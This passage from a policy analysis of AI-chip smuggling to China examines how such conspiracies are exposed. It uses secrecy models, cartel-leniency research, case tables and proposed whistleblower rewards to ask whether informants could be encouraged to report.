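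The 2016 model covered groups that stay the same size or shrink, but schemes can also grow, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extended the model to groups that gain members. The simpler formula above can handle growth by adding up the years each person has known the secret. If five people know it in the first year and 30 in the second, the total is 35 person-years, which gives a 70 per cent chance of survival at the assumed rate. Hsu's operation grew in roughly this way after he lost the Atlanta shipment, although not everyone who joined it knew what he was doing.

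### Why people do not talk independently

Shared loyalty is one reason to doubt the independence assumption. Suppose half of all 30-person schemes consist of relatives and old friends, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of talking in a year, and the other half consist of near-strangers, each with a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent. If everyone had that same 1 per cent chance, 22 per cent of the schemes would stay secret for five years. With the two kinds of group, 46 per cent would, and nearly all of those would be the close-knit ones. The members of long-lasting schemes are therefore probably more loyal than average, and the schemes that prosecutors find early may make smugglers seem worse at keeping secrets than they are.

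Fear can also make all the members less likely to talk at the same time, if an organiser threatens the group or if they believe the authorities will punish them whatever they do. An arrest or a first leak can instead prompt others to talk. The secret is already out by then, so these later leaks do not change the odds in the table, but they may determine whether investigators learn about one shipment or the whole network.

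The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, as Grimes acknowledges. This is a serious omission for smuggling, because BIS detained the Atlanta shipment and the server maker doubted the Thai order without any conspirator talking. The percentages in the table therefore overstate a scheme's overall chance of survival.

### How covert groups limit what people know

Organisers can reduce *n* by telling people only what they need to know for their own jobs. Crime researchers have studied the drawbacks of doing this. Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* summarises Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner's (1993) work on price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. According to Geis in *White Collar Crime*, the defendants included several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse.

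Baker and Faulkner compared three price-fixing conspiracies, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines. The turbine conspiracy was the most centralised, even though it involved more complicated decisions than the other two, and research on lawful organisations suggests that complicated work goes best when people at many levels can decide things for themselves. Switchgear and transformers involved routine orders, and those conspiracies could run in two tiers, with a buffer between the senior people and those who did the work.

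Chip smuggling seems to involve both kinds of task. Moving and relabelling boxes is routine, so organisers can give it to workers who know only an address and a time. Non-routine tasks, such as answering a compliance team or recovering seized goods, require people who understand enough of the scheme to tell a consistent story. More people are therefore likely to learn about the scheme when something goes wrong, as happened when the Gatekeeper smugglers tried to get their goods back.

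Baker and Faulkner also found that being central to a conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by belonging to a decentralised one. On this evidence, a buffer between the tiers did not keep a conspiracy's members safe. But a verdict depends on what prosecutors can prove as well as on who talked. The comparison with smuggling is also less direct because every firm in a cartel knows that it belongs to one, while smugglers can rely on firms that do not know what they are part of.

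The criminologist Carlo Morselli and colleagues described this problem in 2007 as a trade-off between efficiency and security, according to Manzi and Calderoni in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (2026). Members who share information freely can work quickly and solve problems together, but each can then reveal more. Keeping them apart makes the group safer but slower and harder to expand. English's request to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails is a small example. He may have wanted their help with the compliance review, but adding them let the server maker see who they were.

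Connections between groups matter as well as secrecy within them. *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks* (Morselli and Giguere, 2006) examines a drug-importing network that police had monitored for two years. Most participants with lawful occupations had only minor roles, but a few were critical because they brought in other people and managed relationships among them. English, who had a supplier partnership, and Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board, allegedly played such roles. A report from one of them would do far more damage than a report from a driver, so the number of people who know is only a rough guide to how exposed a scheme is.

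Manzi and Calderoni tested the trade-off between efficiency and security with a computer simulation of a drug-trafficking group, based on a police investigation in Naples. The simulation covered five years under different levels of arrests. Groups that put efficiency first did better when arrests were few, and groups that put security first were more likely to survive when arrests were many. The simulation could compare the two strategies more directly than earlier studies, which had mostly described networks that police had already broken up. However, its results depend on rules drawn largely from one drug case.

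If chip smugglers respond in the same way, a group chat with 20 to 30 members makes sense as long as they see little risk of arrest. Stricter enforcement would push them to tell each worker less, but it also seems to make them use more workers, as Hsu's turn to the New York warehouses suggests. A scheme could therefore grow while the number of people able to expose it stayed the same or fell.

Encouraging people to talk may have a similar side effect. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models organisers who choose how widely to share information according to how much the authorities can extract from a captured member. In such a model, making informants more useful to the police gives organisers a reason to let fewer people know anything useful. The policy can still hurt the organisers, because a group that shares less information works less well, but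 counting the extra informants would miss this effect.

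## What counts as defection, and what has exposed the schemes so far

Giving smugglers more reason to talk will expose more schemes only if talking is how schemes come to light. Five different events can put investigators on to a scheme or give them more evidence about it, and it is easy to treat all of them as signs that smugglers can't keep secrets:

- A guilty participant goes to the authorities before they know of his part (a self-report).
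- An outsider who has seen something odd tells the authorities.
- Someone in the trade talks to a journalist.
- A defendant makes a deal with prosecutors after an arrest.
- A customs officer, inspector or bank notices something without help from anyone in the scheme.

### Self-reports and plea deals

Competition authorities offer leniency to get information they don't already have. A member of a secret cartel knows who belongs to it and what they agreed, but normally has strong reasons to keep quiet. Leniency gives members a reason to confess, and because the first to come forward gets the most leniency, it also makes each of them worry that another will go first.

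Of the five events, only a self-report works this way. A warehouse manager who reports strange labels has committed no crime, so a promise not to prosecute him gives him no reason to report. He is more likely to want protection from an angry customer, or a reason to bother. A trader who talks to a reporter gets no promise from a prosecutor and may not name anyone. A customs officer can find the chips by inspecting a shipment, without anyone deciding to talk.

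A defendant who makes a plea deal may tell prosecutors as much as a self-reporter would, but only after they have found the scheme. Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, under a plea agreement that EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026. Less than four weeks later, the Justice Department added Shuwei Shao and the Megaspeed orders to what International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) calls an existing case. Sun may have helped, since he allegedly discussed those orders with Wally Liaw. But prosecutors have not said that he helped, and they had been investigating for about a year before he signed the agreement.

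The Houston case is a clearer example of an arrested person widening a case. Agents arrested one of the relabelling workers over how he had entered the country, and he then described his work for Fanyue Gong. His account, which O'Neill sets out, helped connect Gong to goods that agents had taken from the warehouse 16 days before the worker's arrest.

Alan Hsu pleaded guilty about five months after agents took those goods, but he may have known little about the other two defendants, Gong and Benlin Yuan. They "independently conspired" with employees of the Hong Kong and Shenzhen companies, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A buyer who deals only with his customer may be unable to identify the people who relabel the goods.

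Yuan's employee, the cooperating witness called CW-1, is harder to classify. He told agents about 85 GPUs in the company's Virginia office, and nothing in the affidavit suggests that the agents already knew about them. But law enforcement had approached him first, so this was not a self-report. Fox writes that CW-1 was not cooperating for money or "judicial consideration", but he was applying for permanent residency, which could have made him want to stay on good terms with the government. His case suggests that investigators can sometimes get the benefits of a defection by asking the right employee, if they already know which company to look at.

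### The first lead in each case

The table gives the earliest publicly known lead in each case. It lists the three discoveries in the Houston investigation separately because they came about in different ways. What first drew agents' attention to that network is not public.

| Case | First public lead | Kind of event | Who else could have reported earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's Atlanta shipment | Incorrect shipping information | Probably detection from outside; whether there was also a tip is not public | Staff at the customer; intermediaries, if they knew what the payments were for |
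| Goods in the New Jersey warehouse | A logistics company's representative described the pallets to agents | Information from an outsider; who contacted whom is not public | Relabelling workers; staff at the New York shipping company |
| 85 GPUs in Virginia | CW-1 told agents about them | Cooperation after an approach by agents | Others in the same office |
| Janford Realtor | Not public | Not public | The unnamed people who bought GPUs with Ho |
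| Earthmade Computer | Not public | Not public; the FBI thanked the "private sector" | Sellers, banks, and recipients in Malaysia and Singapore |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Anonymous email to BIS in early 2024 | Tip; the sender is not public | Staff at the server maker |
| Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life | Anonymous tip to the Singapore police | Tip; the sender is not public | Finance staff, freight agents, and auditors sent by the suppliers |
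| Super Micro and Megaspeed | Not public | Not public | Company-1's other staff; the maker of the dummy servers |
| 130 servers in Taiwan | Not public | Not public | Colleagues of the three insiders |

None of the nine cases is confirmed to have started with a self-report, though either of the anonymous tips could have come from a guilty participant. Any of the four cases with no public lead could also have started with a self-report, since prosecutors have good reasons to protect an informant until a trial.

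The New Jersey discovery is the one most likely to have come from an honest outsider's report. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that "a person reported it out of the goodness of their heart". If he is right, the logistics company's representative, or someone else, went to the agents unprompted. But Grunewald may have been relying on the same affidavits, which don't make clear who contacted whom first.

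Government records could have exposed the relabelled goods sooner. The New York shipping company began declaring exports of "adapters" on 12 March 2025 and left the export-control classification field blank. O'Neill writes that a blank field can indicate diversion, though an exporter of real adapters might leave it blank too. Fox says agents searched the records in May, when the declarations had been in the government's system for up to two months. The search therefore seems to have supported a suspicion agents already had.

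The warehouse footage was probably not the first lead in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes dates it to 18 December 2025, and if the attorney general's account is right, the investigation had begun at least ten days earlier.

Super Micro's audit had failed to expose the scheme four months earlier. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but these were allegedly the dummies. The indictment says one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. An inspection that only counts servers can do more harm than no inspection, because it gives the seller a document showing that the goods are where they should be.

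The suppliers in the Singapore case may have had a similar opportunity. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Aperia International's alleged sales continued until February 2025. It is not publicly known whether auditors visited the company in those two months.

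Sellers can also provide evidence after investigators have found a scheme. *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a source told Reuters in December 2026 that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia and were treating it as a witness. A subpoenaed order history can show who bought what, but prosecutors must first know what to ask for.

### What traders have told journalists

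People in the trade have talked to reporters fairly freely. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal described a 26-year-old Chinese student who was paid $100 a chip to carry six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in his luggage. The next month, vendors in Shenzhen told The New York Times about their sales, and one business owner showed its reporters messages about a $103 million delivery of servers containing more than 2,000 Nvidia chips.

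In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts and information from people with direct knowledge of the deals. In August 2025 Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel about computer hardware, released a documentary that included interviews with people in China who traded and repaired banned GPUs.

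These people probably talked because they risked little by doing so. Most were in China, where US agents could not arrest them and the local authorities had no obvious interest in enforcing an American rule. Telling strangers what is in stock is also part of a market vendor's job. The student had earned $600 and had no business to protect. A finance chief in Singapore or a sales executive in California would risk much more by talking.

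Prosecutors have not publicly traced any case in the table to these reports. The articles may have led officials to investigate more, but a story about an unnamed trader gives an investigator little to act on. The October 2025 article about Megaspeed did name a company and its chief executive, but Super Micro had stopped selling to Megaspeed about eight months earlier.

Talking to the press therefore counts as defection, but it rarely has the effect that the argument about fragile networks requires. A trader who is quite likely to describe his business to a reporter may still be very unlikely to name his supplier to BIS. Estimating the chance of a report to the authorities from the number of press interviews would give a figure that is far too high.

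### How much BIS can find for itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In these checks, officials try to confirm that a buyer abroad is genuine and is using the goods as promised. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. These figures cover every kind of controlled good, from firearms to laboratory equipment, so the number that involved AI chips is much smaller.

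Export control officers, who work in US embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of the checks. There were 12 officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each averaged about 135 checks a year. One officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. At the average pace, that officer would have made fewer than three checks a week across a region that includes Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

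BIS has expanded since then. Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas in the 2026 fiscal year and wanted 65. The enforcement unit's funding rose from $87 million in 2025 (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) to $122 million in 2026. For 2027, Kessler asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions, up from 299. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

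The enforcement unit's entire 2026 budget would pay for about two orders the size of the one Super Micro put on hold in 2024.

Kessler said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Peters, who runs the unit, said violators exploit its small staff by diverting more goods through more complex networks. Both men were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But if they are right, extra tips may mostly add to the backlog. That could help explain why two years passed between the anonymous email about Tommy Shad English's company and the charges against him.

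Some leads may also have stalled because of interference within the Commerce Department. In *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, 2026), unnamed insiders allege that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies got in the way of investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. If the allegations are true, even an accurate and timely report to BIS might not have led to charges, and a potential informant who suspected this would have had less reason to take the risk.

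Figures on tips are scarce. BDO's *BIS Announces Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program* reports that Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said that since a policy change in April 2023, annual tips had risen by 33 per cent and companies' disclosures of their own potentially serious violations by 80 per cent. Under that policy, a company's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation could count against it.

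These percentages are hard to interpret without totals. A rise of about 33 per cent could be from 30 tips to 40 or from 3,000 to 4,000. The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the policy change contributed. NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* reports that disclosures rose by nearly 80 per cent in the 2023 fiscal year, but half of that year had passed before the policy changed. The United States also introduced its first AI chip controls during that fiscal year, so companies had more rules they could violate.

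Companies that report their own violations are often ordinary exporters whose lawyers have found a mistake. Hao Global would not have sent BIS a voluntary disclosure. A rise in disclosures is therefore weak evidence of whether the people in a smuggling ring would turn each other in.

### The schemes nobody has found

Speaking to The Wire China about the Houston scheme, AI policy analyst Lennart Heim asked, "how many more like them are there?" The prosecuted cases don't show how many schemes remain hidden, and they are probably not representative of those schemes.

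The schemes exposed so far are likely to make smuggling networks look larger than they are. Suppose there are 100 schemes with five members and 100 with thirty, and each member has a 1 per cent chance of giving the scheme away in a year. On average, about 5 of the small schemes and 26 of the large ones would be exposed that year. The exposed schemes would have an average of about 26 members, compared with 17.5 across all 200. Prosecutors may add to this effect if they spend their limited time on the biggest cases.

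The same problem affects estimates of how often people talk. Suppose that in one year informants expose 20 out of 200 schemes, customs officers expose another 20, and the other 160 continue undetected. Informants would account for half of the known cases but would have exposed only a tenth of all schemes. The table of first leads can at best help estimate the share of known cases that began with an informant, and even that estimate is uncertain because four of the table's nine entries are blank. If those four cases began with secret informants, the table understates that share.

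Press estimates suggest that the undiscovered part of the trade is large. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) totals the sums in the Janford, Houston, Super Micro and Earthmade cases at about $974 million. That figure mixes payments with the value of goods and includes some goods that agents stopped. Even so, the total for four cases spanning more than two years is slightly less than the Financial Times's estimate for three months of the trade. The comparison is rough because both totals may include the $510 million of servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in the spring of 2025.

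Random inspections would give a better estimate of how many buyers divert their servers. If BIS mainly checks buyers it already suspects, its results will be too high. It could choose some buyers by lottery from the server makers' sales records. If 15 out of 300 randomly chosen buyers could not produce their servers, the true proportion among all buyers would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent. The inspectors would have to see the machines running, because dummy servers could otherwise be counted as real. The lottery would also have to include American buyers to cover sales inside the United States.

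BIS could also record how it first heard of each scheme, including those that never led to charges, and publish yearly totals without identifying informants. Comparing the schemes found through different sources could then give a rough estimate of how many it had missed. Suppose customs checks found 12 schemes in a year and informants reported 10, including 3 of the 12 that customs found. If informants had also reported a quarter of all schemes, their 10 would mean there were about 40 in total, 21 of them still unknown. This method works only if the two lists are independent. If tips often prompted the customs checks, the lists would overlap too much and the estimate of 40 would be too low.

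## What a participant gains by reporting

Prosecutors have not confirmed that any smuggling scheme was discovered because a guilty participant confessed before they knew about him. This would make sense if confessing usually leaves such a person worse off. That depends on how much he earns from the scheme, how likely he thinks investigators are to find him, and what the authorities would offer him for confessing.

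### Staying, leaving quietly or reporting

A person who knows that the chips are going to China illegally has three options:

- Staying is worth his profit, minus the chance of detection times what he would lose.
- Leaving quietly is worth zero.
- Reporting is worth any reward, minus the penalty he would still face, minus the cost of retaliation and lost work.

In an example with invented numbers, a broker earns $2 million a year from a scheme and has a 10 per cent chance of detection, which would cost him the equivalent of $15 million in fines, lost business and time in prison. Staying is therefore worth $2 million minus an expected loss of $1.5 million, or $500,000. Reporting would cost him $1 million in threats and lost work, so he stays unless the reward exceeds $1.5 million.

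A warehouse worker earns $40,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of losing the equivalent of $1 million. On average he would lose $60,000 by staying, so he should leave. Reporting would cost him $50,000 and quitting costs nothing, so he quits without reporting unless the reward exceeds $50,000. A scheme could lose many of its lowest-paid members this way without the authorities hearing about it.

The examples so far assume that people who leave are safe, but they are still liable for what they have already done. US prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, and the shipping papers and chat messages still exist. If leaving reduces the chance of detection only from 10 to 8 per cent, it is worth minus $1.2 million to the broker and minus $80,000 to the worker. The worker is now better off staying, because quitting would hardly reduce his risk and he would lose his pay.

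Past liability also makes leniency (a promise of reduced or no punishment) more valuable. With full leniency, reporting costs the worker $50,000, less than he expects to lose by staying, so he would report without a reward. If he still faced a fifth of the original penalty after confessing, he would need a reward of more than $190,000.

| Invented example, with past liability | Broker | Warehouse worker |
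|---|---|---|
| Stay | +$500,000 | −$60,000 |
| Leave quietly | −$1.2 million | −$80,000 |
| Report, with full leniency and no reward | −$1 million | −$50,000 |
| Report, with a fifth of the penalty and no reward | −$4 million | −$250,000 |
| Reward needed with full leniency | More than $1.5 million | None |
| Reward needed with a fifth of the penalty | More than $4.5 million | More than $190,000 |

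Leniency alone would persuade the worker to report, but not the broker, who can name the customers. Organisers could also keep the worker quiet by paying him an extra $10,000 a year, which in this example would make staying as attractive as reporting. That is very little for a scheme that handles millions of dollars' worth of chips. If he could also collect a $100,000 reward for reporting, they would have to pay him about $110,000 extra instead of $10,000.

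The numbers leave out a lot. People do not usually value prison time in money, and someone who likes his colleagues may keep quiet even when reporting would leave him better off financially. But the examples suggest that the same offer can affect people in the same scheme very differently.

### Why cartel members race to confess

Competition authorities have the most experience getting guilty parties to report one another. The US Justice Department introduced leniency for cartel members in 1978 but received only about one application a year until it rewrote the policy in 1993. Since then it has automatically granted immunity to a company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, if the company meets certain conditions. It also protects directors and employees who cooperate. After the rewrite, applications rose to more than one a month.

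Only one company in each cartel gets immunity. Virgin Atlantic paid no fine after reporting that it had coordinated fuel surcharges with British Airways. British Airways agreed in 2007 to pay $300 million to settle US charges over its passenger and cargo business.

The broker in the example could face a similar race. He would report without a reward if he thought his chance of detection was above 20 per cent. Investigators alone have a 10 per cent chance of detecting him, so he would report if he believed a partner had about a 12 per cent chance of reporting first. The partner may be making the same calculation about him. If they trust each other, they can stay silent for years, but a rumour or a newspaper article could start a race.

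Massimo Motta and Michele Polo (2003), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, showed that leniency can also encourage crime. Leniency makes cartels easier to prosecute, but it lowers the penalty a company expects when deciding whether to join one. In their model, which has reduced fines but no rewards, companies confess only once an investigation has opened, so Motta and Polo favoured offering leniency at that stage as well.

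Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) considered rewarding the first company to report a cartel with money from the other members' fines. In theory, such a scheme could deter cartels completely without unlimited fines. Spagnolo also found that leniency without a reward can deter cartels, partly because a member that breaks the agreement no longer has to fear that its partners will report it in revenge.

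Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) tested the American policy using twenty years of cartel charges. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller studied the timing of discoveries. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump after the policy starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. The record after 1993 fits this pattern. Miller's model estimates that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and other changes in the 1990s could have contributed to the pattern.

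Laboratory experiments can rule out such changes. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had participants set prices for competing products. Participants could agree to fix prices and later report the agreement. Leniency reduced the number of cartels compared with fines alone, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. When the experimenters added rewards, prices fell to the competitive level. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues found that with leniency, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of finding them by itself, because participants mainly feared that the others would report them. This is encouraging for an agency such as BIS, which has few inspectors, but the participants were risking money, not years in prison.

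Other findings are less favourable. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission dealt with between 1990 and 2003. The leniency programme that began in 1996 shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but Brenner found no clear sign that it broke up existing cartels or deterred new ones. The programme gave companies less certainty than the American one, which may explain its weaker results.

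*When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, 2015) identifies another risk. If leniency cases take up an authority's staff time, it may pursue fewer of the cartels that nobody reports. The number of cartels can then rise even as convictions increase. BIS could easily have this problem, since its enforcement staff say they already have more leads than they can handle.

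### Rival firms and smuggling chains

Cartel members usually do the same job and can each name the others, whereas a smuggler may know only the people immediately before and after him in the chain. Suppose ten people take part in a scheme and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting everyone he can identify. If they all know each other, each has a 37 per cent chance of being named by at least one of the others. If each knows only two others, the chance is about 10 per cent, so he has less reason to hurry to report before they do. He may also have less to offer in return for leniency, although investigators can sometimes follow a chain from one person to the next.

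Leniency also gives no benefit to someone who does not expect to be punished. A customer in Shenzhen may lose his money if a scheme fails, but US prosecutors cannot easily arrest him. Only participants who live in the United States, or who want to travel or do business there, have much reason to rush to report first. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people in the Super Micro case, but agents arrested only two of them.

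A company that exposes a cartel may even benefit commercially, because its competitors have to pay the fines and it can win customers by cutting prices. A broker who reports a smuggling scheme loses his customer and probably his reputation with others. But smuggling profits can be divided very unequally, as they allegedly were at Aperia, so a well-informed colleague could have relatively little to lose.

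The scheme's victims may also have the information the smugglers lack. A server maker knows who placed an order and where it sent the goods, even if a front company lied about everything else. It is large enough to pay a fine and employ lawyers, so it responds to the kind of incentives competition authorities use. Most current American offers are for companies like this.

### What companies get for confessing

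On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide policy on companies that report their own crimes. The policy replaced several others but did not change the antitrust programme, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The department's National Security Division, which handles criminal export cases, then replaced its own policy with the new one, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*.

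A company can expect a declination, a decision not to prosecute, if it reports to the Justice Department, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly, and if there are no serious aggravating circumstances (Musumeci and Finer, 2026, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Under the National Security Division's old policy, it could expect only a non-prosecution agreement, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*.

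Musumeci and Finer point out that telling BIS alone does not satisfy the first condition. BIS runs a separate disclosure programme for civil penalties, open to individuals as well as companies. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In a serious case, voluntary disclosure halves the maximum. For an illegal sale of $61.8 million, the value of the order that Super Micro put on hold in 2024, disclosure would lower the maximum from $123.6 million to $61.8 million. BIS often settles for much less, but a company deciding whether to confess cannot know if it will.

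The German engineering company Bosch was the first to benefit from the new policy in an export case. On 17 June 2026 the National Security Division declined to prosecute Bosch over exports by two of its non-US subsidiaries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First-Ever Corporate Declination*. The exports went to a Chinese party subject to US trade restrictions. BIS still imposed a $36 million penalty, according to *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026). Including the gains Bosch had to give up, the total was about $40 million, according to LexBlog (2026).

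Bosch's case shows that a foreign company can use the policy, but a front company would probably gain little from it. Prosecutors may refuse a declination if the offence was especially serious or if misconduct was widespread in the company, and smuggling may be a front company's only business. Even a company that gets a declination must give up its profits from the offence, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy Creates a Uniform Approach*. An established server maker has more to protect. But Faegre Drinker's *The New DOJ Corporate Enforcement Policy's Application to National Security-Related Investigations* (2026) says that prosecutors may treat even a seemingly minor export violation as serious if it involved sensitive technology or a foreign adversary. Selling AI chips to a Chinese buyer could involve both.

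The closest thing to a corporate self-report in an AI chip case came from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. TechInsights, a research firm, found that TSMC appeared to have made an AI chip for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC learned of this from TechInsights and then reported the violation to the US authorities, perhaps soon after. According to Lawfare, millions of chips had already gone to China by then.

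Criminal charges require wilfulness, and Lawfare adds that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of a violation. A company that does not look closely at its customers may therefore expect no penalty, so it gains nothing from leniency. The prospect of leniency might even discourage an internal inquiry, since the inquiry could uncover a violation that the company would then have to disclose or hide.

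### Employees pay for a company's confession

A company's disclosure can hurt the employee who committed the crime. Jonathan Soong helped export US Army aviation software to a Chinese university while working for Universities Space Research Association, a US research organisation. The association disclosed the case, and in April 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the organisation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Declines to Prosecute Universities Space Research Association for Export Control Violations*. Soong had received a 20-month prison sentence two years earlier.

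Federal prosecutors in Manhattan (SDNY) have made this an explicit aim. In February 2026 they announced a self-reporting programme for companies and said they had used earlier corporate disclosures to charge executives and employees. A company that qualified could get a conditional promise not to prosecute soon after reporting, and one had received its letter within a month. The programme covered fraud and financial misconduct affecting markets, so it would have excluded most chip smuggling. The department-wide policy replaced it about two weeks later.

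Antitrust leniency, by contrast, generally protects cooperating employees along with their company. A sales manager who has helped a cartel can therefore go to his company's lawyers and hope that the company reports first. If he has helped smugglers instead, he has good reason to hide it from them, because his employer could gain immunity by helping to prosecute him. The policy could therefore encourage companies to report while making the people who know most about a scheme less willing to tell their employers.

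SDNY launched a different programme, for individuals, in January 2024. It offered a non-prosecution agreement to someone who revealed crimes the office did not know about and helped it prosecute people who were at least as guilty. This is much closer to what a guilty broker would need. But the programme concentrated on fraud, bribery and failures of corporate control, and it excluded chief executives, chief financial officers and offences involving national security. The national security exclusion would probably rule out most chip cases, even though SDNY is prosecuting the Super Micro case.

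A guilty individual can still have a lawyer negotiate with prosecutors. The prosecutors may agree not to charge him, or to seek a shorter sentence if he testifies, but he cannot know in advance what they will decide. In the Super Micro case, Willy Sun made his deal after his arrest. Someone in Singapore would also risk charges under its fraud law, which a promise from American prosecutors does not affect.

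### Treasury rewards

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, if they exceed $1 million. Its programme covers breaches of economic sanctions and of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for money laundering. Foreigners can apply. The law bars anyone convicted of a crime related to the case from receiving an award.

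The AI chip controls rest on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act. BIS told exporters in 2023 that FinCEN could also reward an informant for a "related action", which might include an export-control case. A chip informant might qualify if, for example, he could also show that a bank had ignored suspicious payments, but a warehouse worker is unlikely to know about those. Even a banker would have to wait for two agencies to finish their cases. There is no public record of a FinCEN award in a chip smuggling case.

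### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS its own reward programme. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In June the Senate's bill was waiting for a vote in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

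Supporters have also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a version that Representative Thomas Kean offered in June. But *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, reproduces a report that listed three other chip bills expected to go into the Senate's defence bill in July, and this one was not among them. BIS has no reward to offer unless Congress enacts the proposal.

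The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects because of his report. Non-citizens could apply unless they are on certain US sanctions or export blacklists. An informant could report anonymously through a lawyer but might have to reveal his name to collect the money. He would also have to submit his information under penalty of perjury.

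The reward depends on somebody being able to pay a fine. The broker in the example would need a fine of more than $5 million to receive his $1.5 million at the highest rate, and more than $15 million at the lowest. If he thought he had only a one-in-four chance of getting paid, he would need a potential award of $6 million, which means a fine of at least $20 million. A large server maker could pay that, but a front company like Hao Global had almost no assets. Seized goods would not necessarily help, because the Senate text bases the size of an award on fines alone. A worker who led agents to $30 million of servers might get nothing if nobody paid a fine.

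The House version requires the department to pay an informant who qualifies, whereas the Senate text only allows it to. But the House version applies only when the fine exceeds $1 million, so the smallest total award would be about $100,000. That would be enough for the warehouse worker in the example if he had full leniency, but not if he still faced a fifth of the penalty. If he shared the award equally with a colleague, each would get about $50,000.

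The House version would also reward reports of violations that happened before the law took effect, as long as the informant reported them after it did. This may be fair to people who could not have known about the reward, but it gives anyone with valuable information a reason to wait until Congress passes the bill. While they wait, the smuggling may continue and a better-informed colleague may report it first.

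### Confessing without immunity

Neither version promises a guilty informant immunity or expressly excludes him from a reward, so he could in principle be prosecuted and paid in the same case. He would have to sign a sworn account of the scheme, possibly including his own crimes, and the Commerce Department could give it to prosecutors. In the model, the reward would go up and the remaining penalty would stay the same.

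The department also cannot reward information that someone obtained "through any means that violates" federal or state criminal law. Congress may mainly have had hackers and thieves in mind, but the department could argue that a conspirator learned about the scheme by committing a crime. The exceptions include one for someone who reasonably believes that the organisation is obstructing an investigation. A participant who knew about the dummy servers at Company-1 might have qualified under that exception, while one who saw only an ordinary shipment might not.

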